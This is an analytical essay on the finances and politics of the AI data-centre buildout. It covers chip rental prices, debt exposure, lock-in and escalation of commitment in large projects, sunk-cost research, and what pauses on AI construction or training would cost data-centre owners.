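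The Ornn prices come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, the October prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November price from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The measures differ, so the table does not show that H100 prices fell in September or that B200 prices rose by 41 percent in the autumn. The H100 prices of $2.69 and $3.28 are comparable, and the rise is surprising for a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent in October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

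High prices suggest that few chips are idle, but they are only indirect evidence of utilisation, the share of time chips spend working. A customer may reserve chips and leave them idle.

In *Data center power*, McDonald (2026), an analyst at the investment firm Janus Henderson, argues that construction will be too slow to produce a glut. McDonald found 157 GW of capacity in 259 announced American projects and expects about 85 GW to be running by 2030, because the rest will lack transformers, fuel, water or skilled workers. This is a good reason to doubt calculations of a glut that count every announced project. But 85 GW is more than four times the capacity of all the sites that Epoch AI had counted, and McDonald does not estimate how much customers will pay to use it. Janus Henderson labels the article a marketing communication.

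The case for a future glut rests on how much AI companies have promised to buy. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, excluding staff pay, which is a third more than the company's current run-rate revenue. In the filing that gives these figures, Anthropic also warns that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

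These commitments would become a burden if Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than the company expected when it made them, even if demand never fell. Today's shortage is weak evidence about 2029, because late construction is partly causing it and much of the delayed capacity will eventually open.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that only some parts of the industry show signs of a bubble. They list speculative data-centre projects among the fragile parts, but think the largest suppliers have enough revenue and profit to support much of their value. That seems the best reading of the evidence. There was no general glut in late 2026, but some builders had borrowed so much that a modest slowdown could ruin them.

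### How duplicate requests inflate power forecasts

Utilities also struggle to forecast demand, because they have to decide how much to build for data centres that may never open. The Texas grid operator's 410 GW of requests is an extreme case. Australia's electricity market operator has done more to work out how much of such demand is real, and Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) describes the results.

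| Stage | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Requests for grid connections | 44 |
| Left after removing unlikely projects and duplicates | 7.9 |
| Capacity needed to meet forecast demand | 6 |
| Average power that this capacity will draw | 2.8 |

Utilities receive duplicate requests when developers compete for the same customer. Suppose a cloud company invites bids for a 200 megawatt site and three developers each apply for a connection. The utility receives requests for 600 megawatts, but only one site will be built. That site will draw about 96 megawatts on average, because data centres typically use about half of the capacity they request. The rest covers peaks in demand and a safety margin.

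The grid must cope with peaks, so the average understates what a utility must build. Even so, a peak a third above the average would be only 128 megawatts. The final figures also depend on the market operator's demand forecast, which could be wrong. Amazon's cloud business, which requests such connections itself, commissioned the briefing.

A utility that builds for all three requests will have lines and power stations that nobody needs. As in Washington, the mistake comes from adding up figures that are not independent.

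### Short-lived chips and long-lived debt

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years and the cost of its data centres over up to 40. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that technology companies overstate their profits by assuming their chips will last longer than they will. The H100's rental price is evidence against him. But a shortage raises the price of old chips, because customers who cannot get new ones have to rent them. A glut would remove that demand when lenders most needed the old chips to hold their value.

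Mike Arougheti, who runs the private lender Ares Management, said in September 2026 that nobody had been able to explain to him how fast that value would fall, as 高 reports in *8.2万亿美元AI盛宴背后，银行业悄然涌入亚洲GPU融资赛道*. Chips also break, and McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, cites a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. At that rate, more than a third of the chips would be out of service after five years if nobody repaired or replaced them.

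An owner will keep an old chip running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. The chip's purchase price doesn't affect that choice, though it strongly affects how much the owner must repay on the loan. Rents can therefore fall far enough to bankrupt the owner while every chip stays in use.

The mismatch is larger for buildings. Suppose a developer borrows $12 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt facility without computers, and repays it over 20 years at 7 percent interest. Equal annual payments would be $1.13 billion. A tenant rents the building for six years, the accounting life of one set of servers, and the next tenant pays half as much. The rents are hypothetical, and the example ignores running costs.

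| Per year | Years 1–6 | Years 7–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1.50 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Loan payment | $1.13 billion | $1.13 billion |
| Left over | $0.37 billion | −$0.38 billion |

When the first tenant leaves, the developer has made six years of payments on the 20-year loan but still owes $9.9 billion, or 83 percent of it, because most of the early payments went on interest. Discounted at 7 percent, the lower rent for the remaining 14 years is worth $6.6 billion. The developer or its lender must absorb the other $3.3 billion.

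Repaying the loan within six years would remove the mismatch but raise the payment to $2.5 billion a year, far more than the rent. A lender could instead insist on a 20-year lease, but the tenant would then bear the risk of paying for a building it no longer wanted. A gas plant built for a single campus raises the same problem.

Loans for chips are usually shorter, but the income from chips can also fall faster. A five-year, $26 billion loan at 7 percent for a gigawatt's worth of computers requires payments of $6.3 billion a year. If rental income after running costs starts at $9 billion and falls by a quarter each year, by the third year it no longer covers the payments.

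### Who pays when revenue falls short

An AI company that earns less than it expected still owes money for the computing capacity it has ordered. If it cannot pay, the loss passes to the companies and people below, depending on their contracts.

| Party | Protection | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | May renegotiate or sublet | Its shareholders lose first |
| Data-centre tenant, often a cloud company | Contract with the AI company | Still owes rent and loan payments |
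| Developer | Lease with the tenant | Empty building and unpaid debt |
| Lender | Claim on contracts, buildings or chips | Collateral may sell for less than the loan |
| Chip supplier | Payment for chips already sold | Fewer sales, and any guarantees it gave |
| Utility customers | Tariffs that make data centres pay, where they exist | Higher bills for unused lines and plants |
| Taxpayers | Usually no direct liability | Lost tax revenue and the cost of any rescue |

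A tenant with other large businesses can absorb a loss that would ruin a specialist. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, has about $50 billion of debt. Analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion in 2026 on revenue of nearly $13 billion, and the company planned to spend $35–39 billion on equipment and buildings. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that in October the yield on one of its bonds rose above 16 percent, and that the yearly cost of insuring its debt reached about 10 percent of the amount insured. Reuters took this to imply a 63 percent chance of default within five years.

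That probability depends on how much lenders would recover. A common approximation is

P = 1 − e^(−5s/L)

Here s is the yearly insurance premium and L is the share of their money that lenders lose in a default. If s is 0.10 and L is 0.5, P is 63 percent. If lenders would lose everything, P is 39 percent at the same premium. Insurers also charge extra for bearing risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than the formula gives.

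CoreWeave's managers say that $104 billion of contracted future revenue can cover its debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reports that part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service. If a data centre is finished late, CoreWeave can therefore owe loan payments before it can bill customers for that capacity.

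Lenders are safest when a financially strong customer has promised to pay. Lambda, another cloud company, borrowed $1 billion for servers in October 2026 at 6.78 percent, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's bond. Two customers with good credit ratings backed the loan, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026).

Without such a customer, lenders have to rely on the chips. McNulty reports that under a $5 billion debt agreement xAI signed in 2025, the lenders may take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster and rent it out if xAI defaults. They would then need engineers who knew how to run it. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors think the chips are worth less as collateral than Nvidia does.

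Nvidia would normally be well protected, because a sale stands even if the customer later goes bankrupt. But it has taken on some of the lenders' risk to keep sales growing. To back loans to GMI Cloud in Taiwan and Zankore in Indonesia, it agreed to buy any computing capacity the borrowers could not sell, in return for a share of their revenue. Its $500 billion capital initiative, announced in August 2026, relies on agreements in principle with six financial firms, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). In a glut, Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling.

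Utility customers could bear losses even though they didn't choose to invest. Marciniak cites a study for Virginia's legislature which found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates, but estimated that building for future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill. If the data centres then used less power than expected, utilities would have to recover the same fixed costs from fewer sales. Taxpayers are less directly exposed, though a lawyer quoted by 高 thinks governments may step in to support chip loans. Anyone who stands to lose also has a reason to lobby against policies that would reduce revenue.

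The losses on a publicly funded railway are easier to trace. Denmark's Great Belt rail tunnel cost 120 percent more than planned, and its income could never come close to covering its costs. The state had approved the project and taxpayers had underwritten the debt, so the government kept the trains running and used tolls from a nearby motorway bridge to pay for the tunnel. With an AI data centre, the shareholders and lenders who chose the risk should take most of the loss, unless utility customers or a government have guaranteed part of it.

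The Channel Tunnel is a closer parallel because private investors paid for it. Flyvbjerg puts their return at minus 14.5 percent a year, yet trains still run through the tunnel. A data centre could also keep operating after its owner went bankrupt, but whoever bought it would soon have to pay for new chips.

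## How projects become politically hard to stop

A government can commit itself to a railway years before parliament votes on it. Ministers choose a route, announce it, sign an agreement with a neighbouring country and start buying land, and by then a refusal would embarrass a lot of people. Once construction begins, workers, suppliers, lenders and local councils also depend on the railway being finished. The result is lock-in, where the alternatives are effectively out of reach. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes this from path dependence, in which past decisions make some options more expensive.

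### From a preferred option to a point of no return

*Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects* (Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee, 2021) divides the period before approval into three stages. Decision-makers start with many options. An early choice then narrows their attention until they barely consider the others. Lock-in follows when changing course would mean losing so much that nobody treats it as possible. Most of what decision-makers have put in by this point is time and reputation, and a minister who has defended one route for four years does not want to have wasted them.

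Once a project is approved, more people have money at stake in it. Contractors hire staff, lenders count on the revenue and councils plan around the taxes, even though some of them were indifferent to the project at first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, lists coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance arrangements among the sources of lock-in, and notes that technical superiority often matters less.

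Finishing an unprofitable project can be reasonable if it opens up other business for the company. Researchers call this warranted continuation. The managers have compared the alternatives and could still stop, but an outsider who sees only that the project continued cannot easily tell this from lock-in.

### Two Dutch railways

The Netherlands formally decided in 1996 to build the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight line connecting the port of Rotterdam with Germany, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Brussels and Paris. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (2010) that the real decision came in 1992, when the cabinet started the formal planning procedure for each line.

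The study searched parliamentary inquiry reports and government progress reports for four signs of lock-in: sunk costs, a need for justification, escalating commitment, and inflexibility that closed off alternatives. It then examined whether the government could still have withdrawn at each step.

They found all four on the Betuweroute. A 1990 transport plan included the line before anyone had properly compared it with barges or with heavier use of existing track. As criticism grew, the cabinet started the planning procedure while commissioning research into whether the line was justified. The inquiry concluded that the procedure made the decision harder to reverse, and that the cabinet had intended this. An agreement with Germany followed. When the economic and environmental arguments weakened, politicians called the line a "strategic decision".

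HSL-South was more popular, and its lock-in came mostly from abroad. Ministers from four countries had agreed on a high-speed network in 1986, and international talks set a design speed of 300 km/h. The cabinet kept to that speed, which limited the possible routes, and none of the arguments for it proved accurate.

The next table shows how the measured overrun changes with the starting date. The estimates are calculated from the final costs and the overruns that Cantarelli and colleagues report.

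| | Betuweroute | HSL-South |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1992 | €2.8 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Estimate in 1996 | €4.1 billion | €3.4 billion |
| Final cost | €4.7 billion | €7.2 billion |
| Overrun measured from 1992 | 64.6% | 403.7% |
| Overrun measured from 1996 | 12.7% | 110% |

About 70 percent of the Betuweroute's cost growth, and about a third of HSL-South's, came before the formal decision. The usual measure counts only growth after that decision, so the Betuweroute's costs look fairly well controlled.

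These figures do not show how much lock-in cost, because an earlier baseline usually gives a larger overrun whether or not anyone was locked in. A better sign of lock-in is that the government approved HSL-South even though its estimate had more than doubled in four years, but ministers may still have thought the line was worth the money.

Cantarelli and colleagues' choice of 1992 as the point of no return is also a judgement, since they write that withdrawal remained possible until construction started. The government could legally have stopped in 1995, but its members thought the political damage would be too great. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect has not been proven, and recommend interviewing the people who made the decisions.

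Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee later approached 154 politicians who had been in parliament at the time of the Betuweroute, and fifteen of them ranked statements about how the decision was made. The politicians differed in how much risk they saw, but even the more cautious did not expect enough regret to make them avoid lock-in. This is thin evidence because only fifteen people took part and they were recalling a controversy more than a decade old, though they had first-hand knowledge of it.

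Opposition may even have strengthened politicians' commitment to the Betuweroute. Research on the line found that protest produced better information about it but also made it harder for politicians to change their minds, because they feared losing credibility.

### Expo 86

In 1978, British Columbia expected to lose $6 million on a world's fair in Vancouver. By 1985 the projected loss was over $300 million, and the provincial government was still going ahead. *Expo 86* (Ross and Staw, 1986) used the fair as a model case of escalation of commitment, which psychologists had mostly studied in laboratories. Escalation means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

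Ross and Staw sorted the causes into four groups. The explanations below follow Rice's *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (2010), a critical history of the research. The examples come from Bowen and Radzicki's *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (1991), for which they interviewed the provincial premier, Bill Bennett.

| Cause | How it keeps a project going | Possible example at Expo 86 |
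|---|---|---|
| Project | Stopping is expensive, or the benefits come only at the end | Revenue would start only when the fair opened |
| Psychological | People justify earlier choices and read unclear news favourably | Bennett was sure of large benefits but never tried to estimate them |
| Social | Leaders fear losing face or want to look determined | Bennett fought two elections after planning began |
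| Organisational | Staff resist closure, or the project becomes part of an organisation's identity | A public corporation existed to put on the fair |

Ross and Staw proposed that project and psychological causes come first and organisational ones take over later. The Shoreham nuclear plant, which they studied later, did not fit this order, and Rice reports that Staw came to treat the order as an idealised pattern. In his later model, all the causes act together, and he adds outside pressure, for example from local businesses and governments. The sequence from early attachment to economic dependence is therefore a common route to lock-in, but some projects will skip steps or go through them in a different order.

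The cost of stopping Expo rose quickly. In April 1984 its chairman, Jim Pattison, advised Bennett to cancel unless the building unions accepted a settlement. Pattison estimated the write-off at about $80 million plus some lawsuits, compared with about $950 million if the project carried on to the end of 1985. Bennett later told Bowen and Radzicki, "Once you've started to build, it's too late".

Bowen and Radzicki argue that the government may have been acting sensibly. They propose that decision-makers compare four quantities, and their hypotheses amount to a single rule. Carry on if

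B₁ − C₁ ≥ B₂ − C₂

B₁ and C₁ are the expected benefits and costs of finishing, and B₂ and C₂ are those of stopping. Suppose finishing the fair would cost $950 million and bring benefits of $800 million, a net loss of $150 million, while stopping would lose $80 million. The government should stop. But if it also thinks cancellation would do $100 million of damage to the province's reputation, stopping would lose $180 million and the government should finish. Nobody can measure the reputational damage well, so a premier who wants to continue can easily persuade himself that it is large.

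Expo may not have been a failure. *A theoretical evaluation and empirical investigation into explanations for the escalation* (Donohue, 2006) notes that the fair was also meant to renew part of the city, and that studies counting wider social benefits found it had succeeded. Its backers never expected it to make a profit, so its operating loss is a poor measure of whether it succeeded.

### What case studies of troubled projects leave out

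Ross and Staw chose a project with a soaring deficit, and Cantarelli and colleagues chose two with large overruns. Early promises and neglected alternatives may be just as common in projects that turn out well, so researchers can't link them to failure without comparing failed projects with successful ones. *De Westerscheldetunnel*, a Dutch study of a road tunnel that it presents as a success, is the kind of work needed for this comparison. Researchers also need cases in which officials made promises and then withdrew.

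Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator who knows that a railway went over budget may read an ordinary international agreement as a trap. Cantarelli and colleagues found evidence against lock-in even in their own cases. For example, the Dutch government replaced an early transport plan after a poor reception and added a stop at Antwerp to the high-speed line. These studies are good evidence of how lock-in can work, but we cannot infer from them how often it happens or how likely an AI project is to suffer from it.

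### Who depends on AI construction

AI data centres now have many of the supporters this research would predict. The 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that a typical data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running. Builders therefore depend on a steady flow of new projects. The study also valued the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres at $928 million in one year. Companies that plan around such an exemption will probably fight its removal.

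Utilities are committed for longer. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that grid investments come in large steps and that their cost can shift between customers. Once a utility has built a line for a data centre, its other customers therefore have a reason to want the data centre to keep paying, whether it trains new models or runs old ones.

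Anyone with a pension invested in the American stock market probably owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Politicians may also worry about growth, but Furman estimates that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, so the direct loss from a slowdown would probably be modest. A fall in share prices could do more damage by making households spend less.

It is harder to show that these interests have changed policy. The clearest evidence is a $3.26 billion loan that the federal government approved for about 100 transmission projects in Texas to meet demand from data centres (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger has opposed bans on data centres and defended the industry's importance to the economy and national security. Her statements show that politicians use the economic argument, but not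 that it determined their decisions.

Lobbying is also well documented, but its effect is not. In August 2025, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The donors' aims are clear, but to show influence, researchers would need evidence that officials dropped or weakened a rule because of such pressure. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry found such evidence for the railways, but AI construction has had no similar inquiry. Some officials have also decided against the industry. New Mexico's land office refused a pipeline route for Project Jupiter, and Lordstown banned further data centres.

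These groups would not all oppose the same policies. The table is an inference from how each one earns its money.

| Group | Under a construction moratorium | Under a development pause |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Lose new work quickly | Lose work only if investors cancel sites |
| Utilities | Lose expected growth | Lose little while data centres keep running |
| Owners of existing data centres | May charge higher rents | Must find other uses for chips that train models |
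| Chip suppliers | Sell fewer chips for new sites | Lose sales if customers expect less revenue |
| AI developers | Pay more for scarce capacity | Lose revenue expected from new models |

Builders and utilities have strong reasons to resist a moratorium and weaker ones to resist a pause. AI developers and their investors have reasons to resist both, although a company with plenty of capacity might gain from a moratorium that held back its rivals.

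### Guarantees for data centres

OpenAI's planned campus in southern Ohio shows several steps towards lock-in before most of the money has been spent. The project would have a capacity of 10 GW and could cost more than $500 billion including chips, with a first phase expected by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026; headline figure in Singapore dollars). Because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, the SoftBank-owned developer could borrow on better terms if Nvidia promised to cover some of the payments.

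In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a financing guarantee of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that by August it had cut the proposal to less than $120 billion. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) puts the final figure at $105 billion and reports that OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment at the site. That promise rules out other suppliers years before most of the chips arrive. Nvidia has kept some freedom, because the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. The cut also shows that a company can still reduce a very large commitment before it signs.

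The project depends on governments, even though the guarantee is private. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that the US government controls the campus's power supply and that Japan is funding the campus under a trade deal. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was helping to decide who would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. A future administration that wanted to halt the campus would have to consider the US government's role in the project and its agreement with Japan, much as Dutch ministers had to consider their agreement with Germany.

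OpenAI has come close to asking for a public guarantee. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for loans, but she soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. But OpenAI had asked the government a month earlier to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

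A loan guarantee would probably discourage later regulation more than a tax credit would. The government pays a tax credit whether the project succeeds or fails, so a failure costs it nothing more. If it guarantees a $10 billion loan, any rule that bankrupts the borrower could cost taxpayers up to $10 billion, less whatever the lenders recover, so the treasury would have a reason to oppose the rule.

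Some people expect a rescue even without a formal guarantee. In *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments may bail out data centres because AI is useful for surveillance. He compares this to how European elites built roads and removed alternatives until life without a car became very difficult. His argument is a prediction about motives, and he cites no government that has made such a plan.

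### How AI data centres differ from railways

Individual AI projects should be easier to stop than public railways, because private owners can abandon them without a vote in parliament and lenders can refuse to fund the next phase. But both Dutch lines also began with plans for private money. The government assumed that investors would pay half the cost of HSL-South, a figure based more on the ministry's ambitions than on market interest. By the time private finance for the Betuweroute proved impossible, the project had gone too far to abandon, and some parties that had treated private finance as a condition of their support felt deceived. Private money protects taxpayers only if investors are bound to pay before the government commits itself.

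AI data centres also have many owners, whereas a railway has one sponsor that can cancel it. When OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the capacity and construction continued. Competition therefore makes it easier for one company to leave a project but harder for anyone to stop the whole buildout. There are still fewer independent decision-makers than the number of sites suggests. Marciniak notes that rented capacity and open models have made the market easier to enter, but that it still depends on advanced chips and the largest cloud companies. A policy that restricted chip sales or cloud capacity would therefore affect many projects at once.

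The greatest difference is that a data centre can serve other uses, while a freight line between Rotterdam and Germany can carry only trains. During a pause in AI development, a data centre could keep earning money by running existing models, so its owner would have less reason to fight the pause than the size of the investment suggests.

Conversion to ordinary cloud computing would be much less attractive. The same number of ordinary racks would need only about a tenth of the power, leaving most of the generators, transformers and cooling equipment unused. An owner facing that loss would lobby to keep running AI in the hall, even with no interest in training a more capable model.

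## Sunk costs and the price of a pause

A data-centre owner may oppose a pause to protect the site's future income, which is a sound reason to carry on. The owner may instead be unwilling to write off money already spent, a mistake that economists call the sunk-cost fallacy.

### When to carry on

Suppose an owner has spent S on a project. Carrying on will bring further benefits B and further costs C, so the final result will be B − C − S. Stopping lets the owner take the best alternative, such as selling the site, which is worth A. The final result is then A − S. The past spending appears in both results and cancels out, so the owner should carry on if

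B > C + A

All three are expected values in today's money. Bowen and Radzicki's rule for Expo 86 is the same comparison, except that A here combines the benefits and costs of stopping.

Past spending can make a bad project worth finishing, because it reduces how much is left to pay. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus needs a $12 billion facility and $26 billion of computers, but demand is weaker than the owner hoped, so it will earn only $30 billion over its life, after running costs and in today's money.

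| Stage | Already spent | Still to pay | Future income | Gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0 | $38 billion | $30 billion | −$8 billion |
| Building finished | $12 billion | $26 billion | $30 billion | $4 billion |
| Computers installed | $38 billion | $0 | $30 billion | $30 billion |

The owner should not have started. But once the building is up, buying the computers makes sense unless someone offers more than $4 billion for the empty building. By then the owner will be much harder to persuade to stop, even though continuing is not a mistake.

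Some promoters have used sunk costs deliberately. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. The executive expected that by the time they challenged the licence, a million tons of steel and concrete would be in the ground and "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but a plant that is nearly complete may be worth finishing. Their other example is a clearer case of the fallacy. In 1981 a US senator defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars" to end a project that had already absorbed $1.1 billion. He mentioned only what the government had spent, not what the canal would cost or earn from then on.

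### The classic experiments

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked business students to imagine running a company whose earnings were falling. Each student gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, then read invented results for both over the next five years. Half read that their chosen division had done badly, and half read that it had done well. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Those who read bad results gave 64.8 percent to their original choice, compared with 46.0 percent among those who read good results. The effect was weaker among other students, who read that someone else had made the first decision, which suggests that people invest more to justify their own earlier choices.

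Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that the students did not have enough information to work out which division would return more. The experiment therefore does not show that they chose badly. A student could reasonably have thought that the struggling division needed the money more.

In an experiment with real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay one of three prices, then counted the tickets each person used. They left out six people who had bought tickets as couples.

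| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price went more often in the first half of the season, although all three groups could see the same plays at no further cost. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences had disappeared by the second half, and were statistically significant in the first only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people care how much they have spent.

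In the aircraft experiment, students imagined running a company that was 90 percent of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival then started selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the money. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 students whether to spend $1 million on starting work on such a plane when the rival's was already on sale, and only 10 said yes. The result was the same when they asked a third group about spending $10 million.

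The first group, however, could get a $10 million plane by paying another $1 million. The other two would have had to accept a $1 million plane or pay the full $10 million. The groups did not all face the same remaining cost for the same plane, so the experiment mixes the effect of past spending with the appeal of a nearly finished project.

Arkes and Blumer explain their results with Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. If the pain of losing x million dollars is √x, the first million causes 1 unit of pain. Someone who has already lost $10 million feels only 0.15 units more on losing an eleventh, and so is more willing to risk it. Students who had read about the unfinished plane also gave it a higher chance of financial success, 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who had read that the company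 had not started.

### Later results

Other researchers replicated Staw's finding many times, but some later attempts failed. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, changing the decision from research to advertising or product design. On average, students put 54.1 percent into their original choice after bad news and 55.2 percent after good news, so they showed no tendency to favour failing projects.

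In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to another 365 people. Participants gave more to divisions that had done well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's students had explained their first choice, which might matter if people escalate to justify themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw.

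The broader claim, that people are more likely to continue something they have already paid for, has better support. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who has already invested is keener to continue than 69 percent of people who have not. The effect was 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project.

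The effects behind these averages vary widely. Roth and colleagues describe a field experiment in Zambia that sold a water purifier to households at different prices and found no sign that those who paid more used it more. Most of the studies they combined asked people, often students, about imaginary money. Only three samples consisted of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. Economic training did not reliably reduce the effect, and in project decisions the effect was larger when more time had passed since the first investment. Both results are discouraging for projects that take years to build, though a board with auditors and lenders may behave differently from students answering a questionnaire.

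*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) comes closer to isolating a mistake. Participants worked to earn a lottery with real rewards and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Most swapped, but 23 percent kept the old lottery. About a third of the effect came from people's general attachment to things they own.

### Sound reasons that look like the fallacy

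People can have good reasons to take past spending into account. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) lists information, reputation, and limits on money and time.

Decision-makers who no longer remember why they began a project can learn something from how much they have already spent on it. *Mnemonomics* models an investor who pays for a project in two stages and may have forgotten the original forecast by the second. A large first payment suggests that the investor once expected a high return, so it is sensible to give that payment some weight. The same reasoning applies to organisations when staff leave. Past spending is a poor justification for continuing if the company still has the original forecast, or if new evidence has made that forecast out of date.

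A cloud company that abandons a half-built campus may damage its reputation and have to offer its next builder or lender better terms. That future cost belongs in the decision about whether to continue. A chief executive's embarrassment, however, harms the executive rather than the shareholders, so an executive who continues a project for fear of looking foolish may be acting rationally even though the decision is a mistake for the company.

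Limited financing can also justify continuing a project. A developer that has borrowed $12 billion to put up a building may be unable to borrow another $12 billion for a better one elsewhere. Its best available alternative is then worth less than a richer company's would be.

To separate these reasons from the sunk-cost fallacy, one can ask whether a buyer who got the project for free would finish it. If so, the project is worth finishing regardless of what the present owner has spent. If not, the owner needs to identify a future harm from stopping that the buyer would not face, such as lost trust.

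No published study appears to have measured directly whether past spending changes decisions about AI policy. Researchers have tested AI models themselves for the sunk-cost effect, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports none in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, compared with about 35 percentage points in people. That result does not show how ministers or executives decide. A direct test would give officials identical forecasts of the costs and benefits of a pause and vary only how much companies had already spent. Without such a test, opposition to a pause from companies with large investments is weak evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy, because those companies also stand to lose large future revenues.

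### Running a finished campus

In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which $6.2 billion is for the computers, $1.6 billion for the facility, and about $0.7 billion for electricity and other running costs. Once the computers are in place, switching them off saves only the $0.7 billion a year.

The owner would therefore save money by closing only if income fell from $8.5 billion a year to about $0.7 billion, a drop of more than 90 percent. If running costs were twice as high, the drop would still have to exceed 80 percent. Closing sooner would make sense only if the computers could be sold for more than they would earn where they are, which is unlikely in an industry-wide slump.

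This commitment lasts only as long as the computers do. After about six years, the owner has to decide whether to spend tens of billions of dollars replacing them. Because none of that money is sunk yet, the owner may close a campus in its seventh year even if it was certain to stay open in its third.

### The cost of three kinds of pause

A pause costs an owner the future income it removes, less any running costs it saves. The table compares three policies for a finished one-gigawatt campus over one year. It assumes the campus normally earns $10 billion, 60 percent from running existing models for customers and 40 percent from training new ones. These figures are invented. Running costs are $0.7 billion unless the whole site closes. The last column subtracts $7.8 billion a year for the building and computers.

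| Policy | Revenue | Revenue lost | Left after running costs | Left after paying for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $10 billion | – | $9.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| No new construction | $10 billion | $0 | $9.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| No training of more capable models; owner rents out the training chips at half price | $8 billion | $2 billion | $7.3 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| No training of more capable models; training chips stand idle | $6 billion | $4 billion | $5.3 billion | −$2.5 billion |
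| Full shutdown | $0 | $10 billion | $0 | −$7.8 billion |

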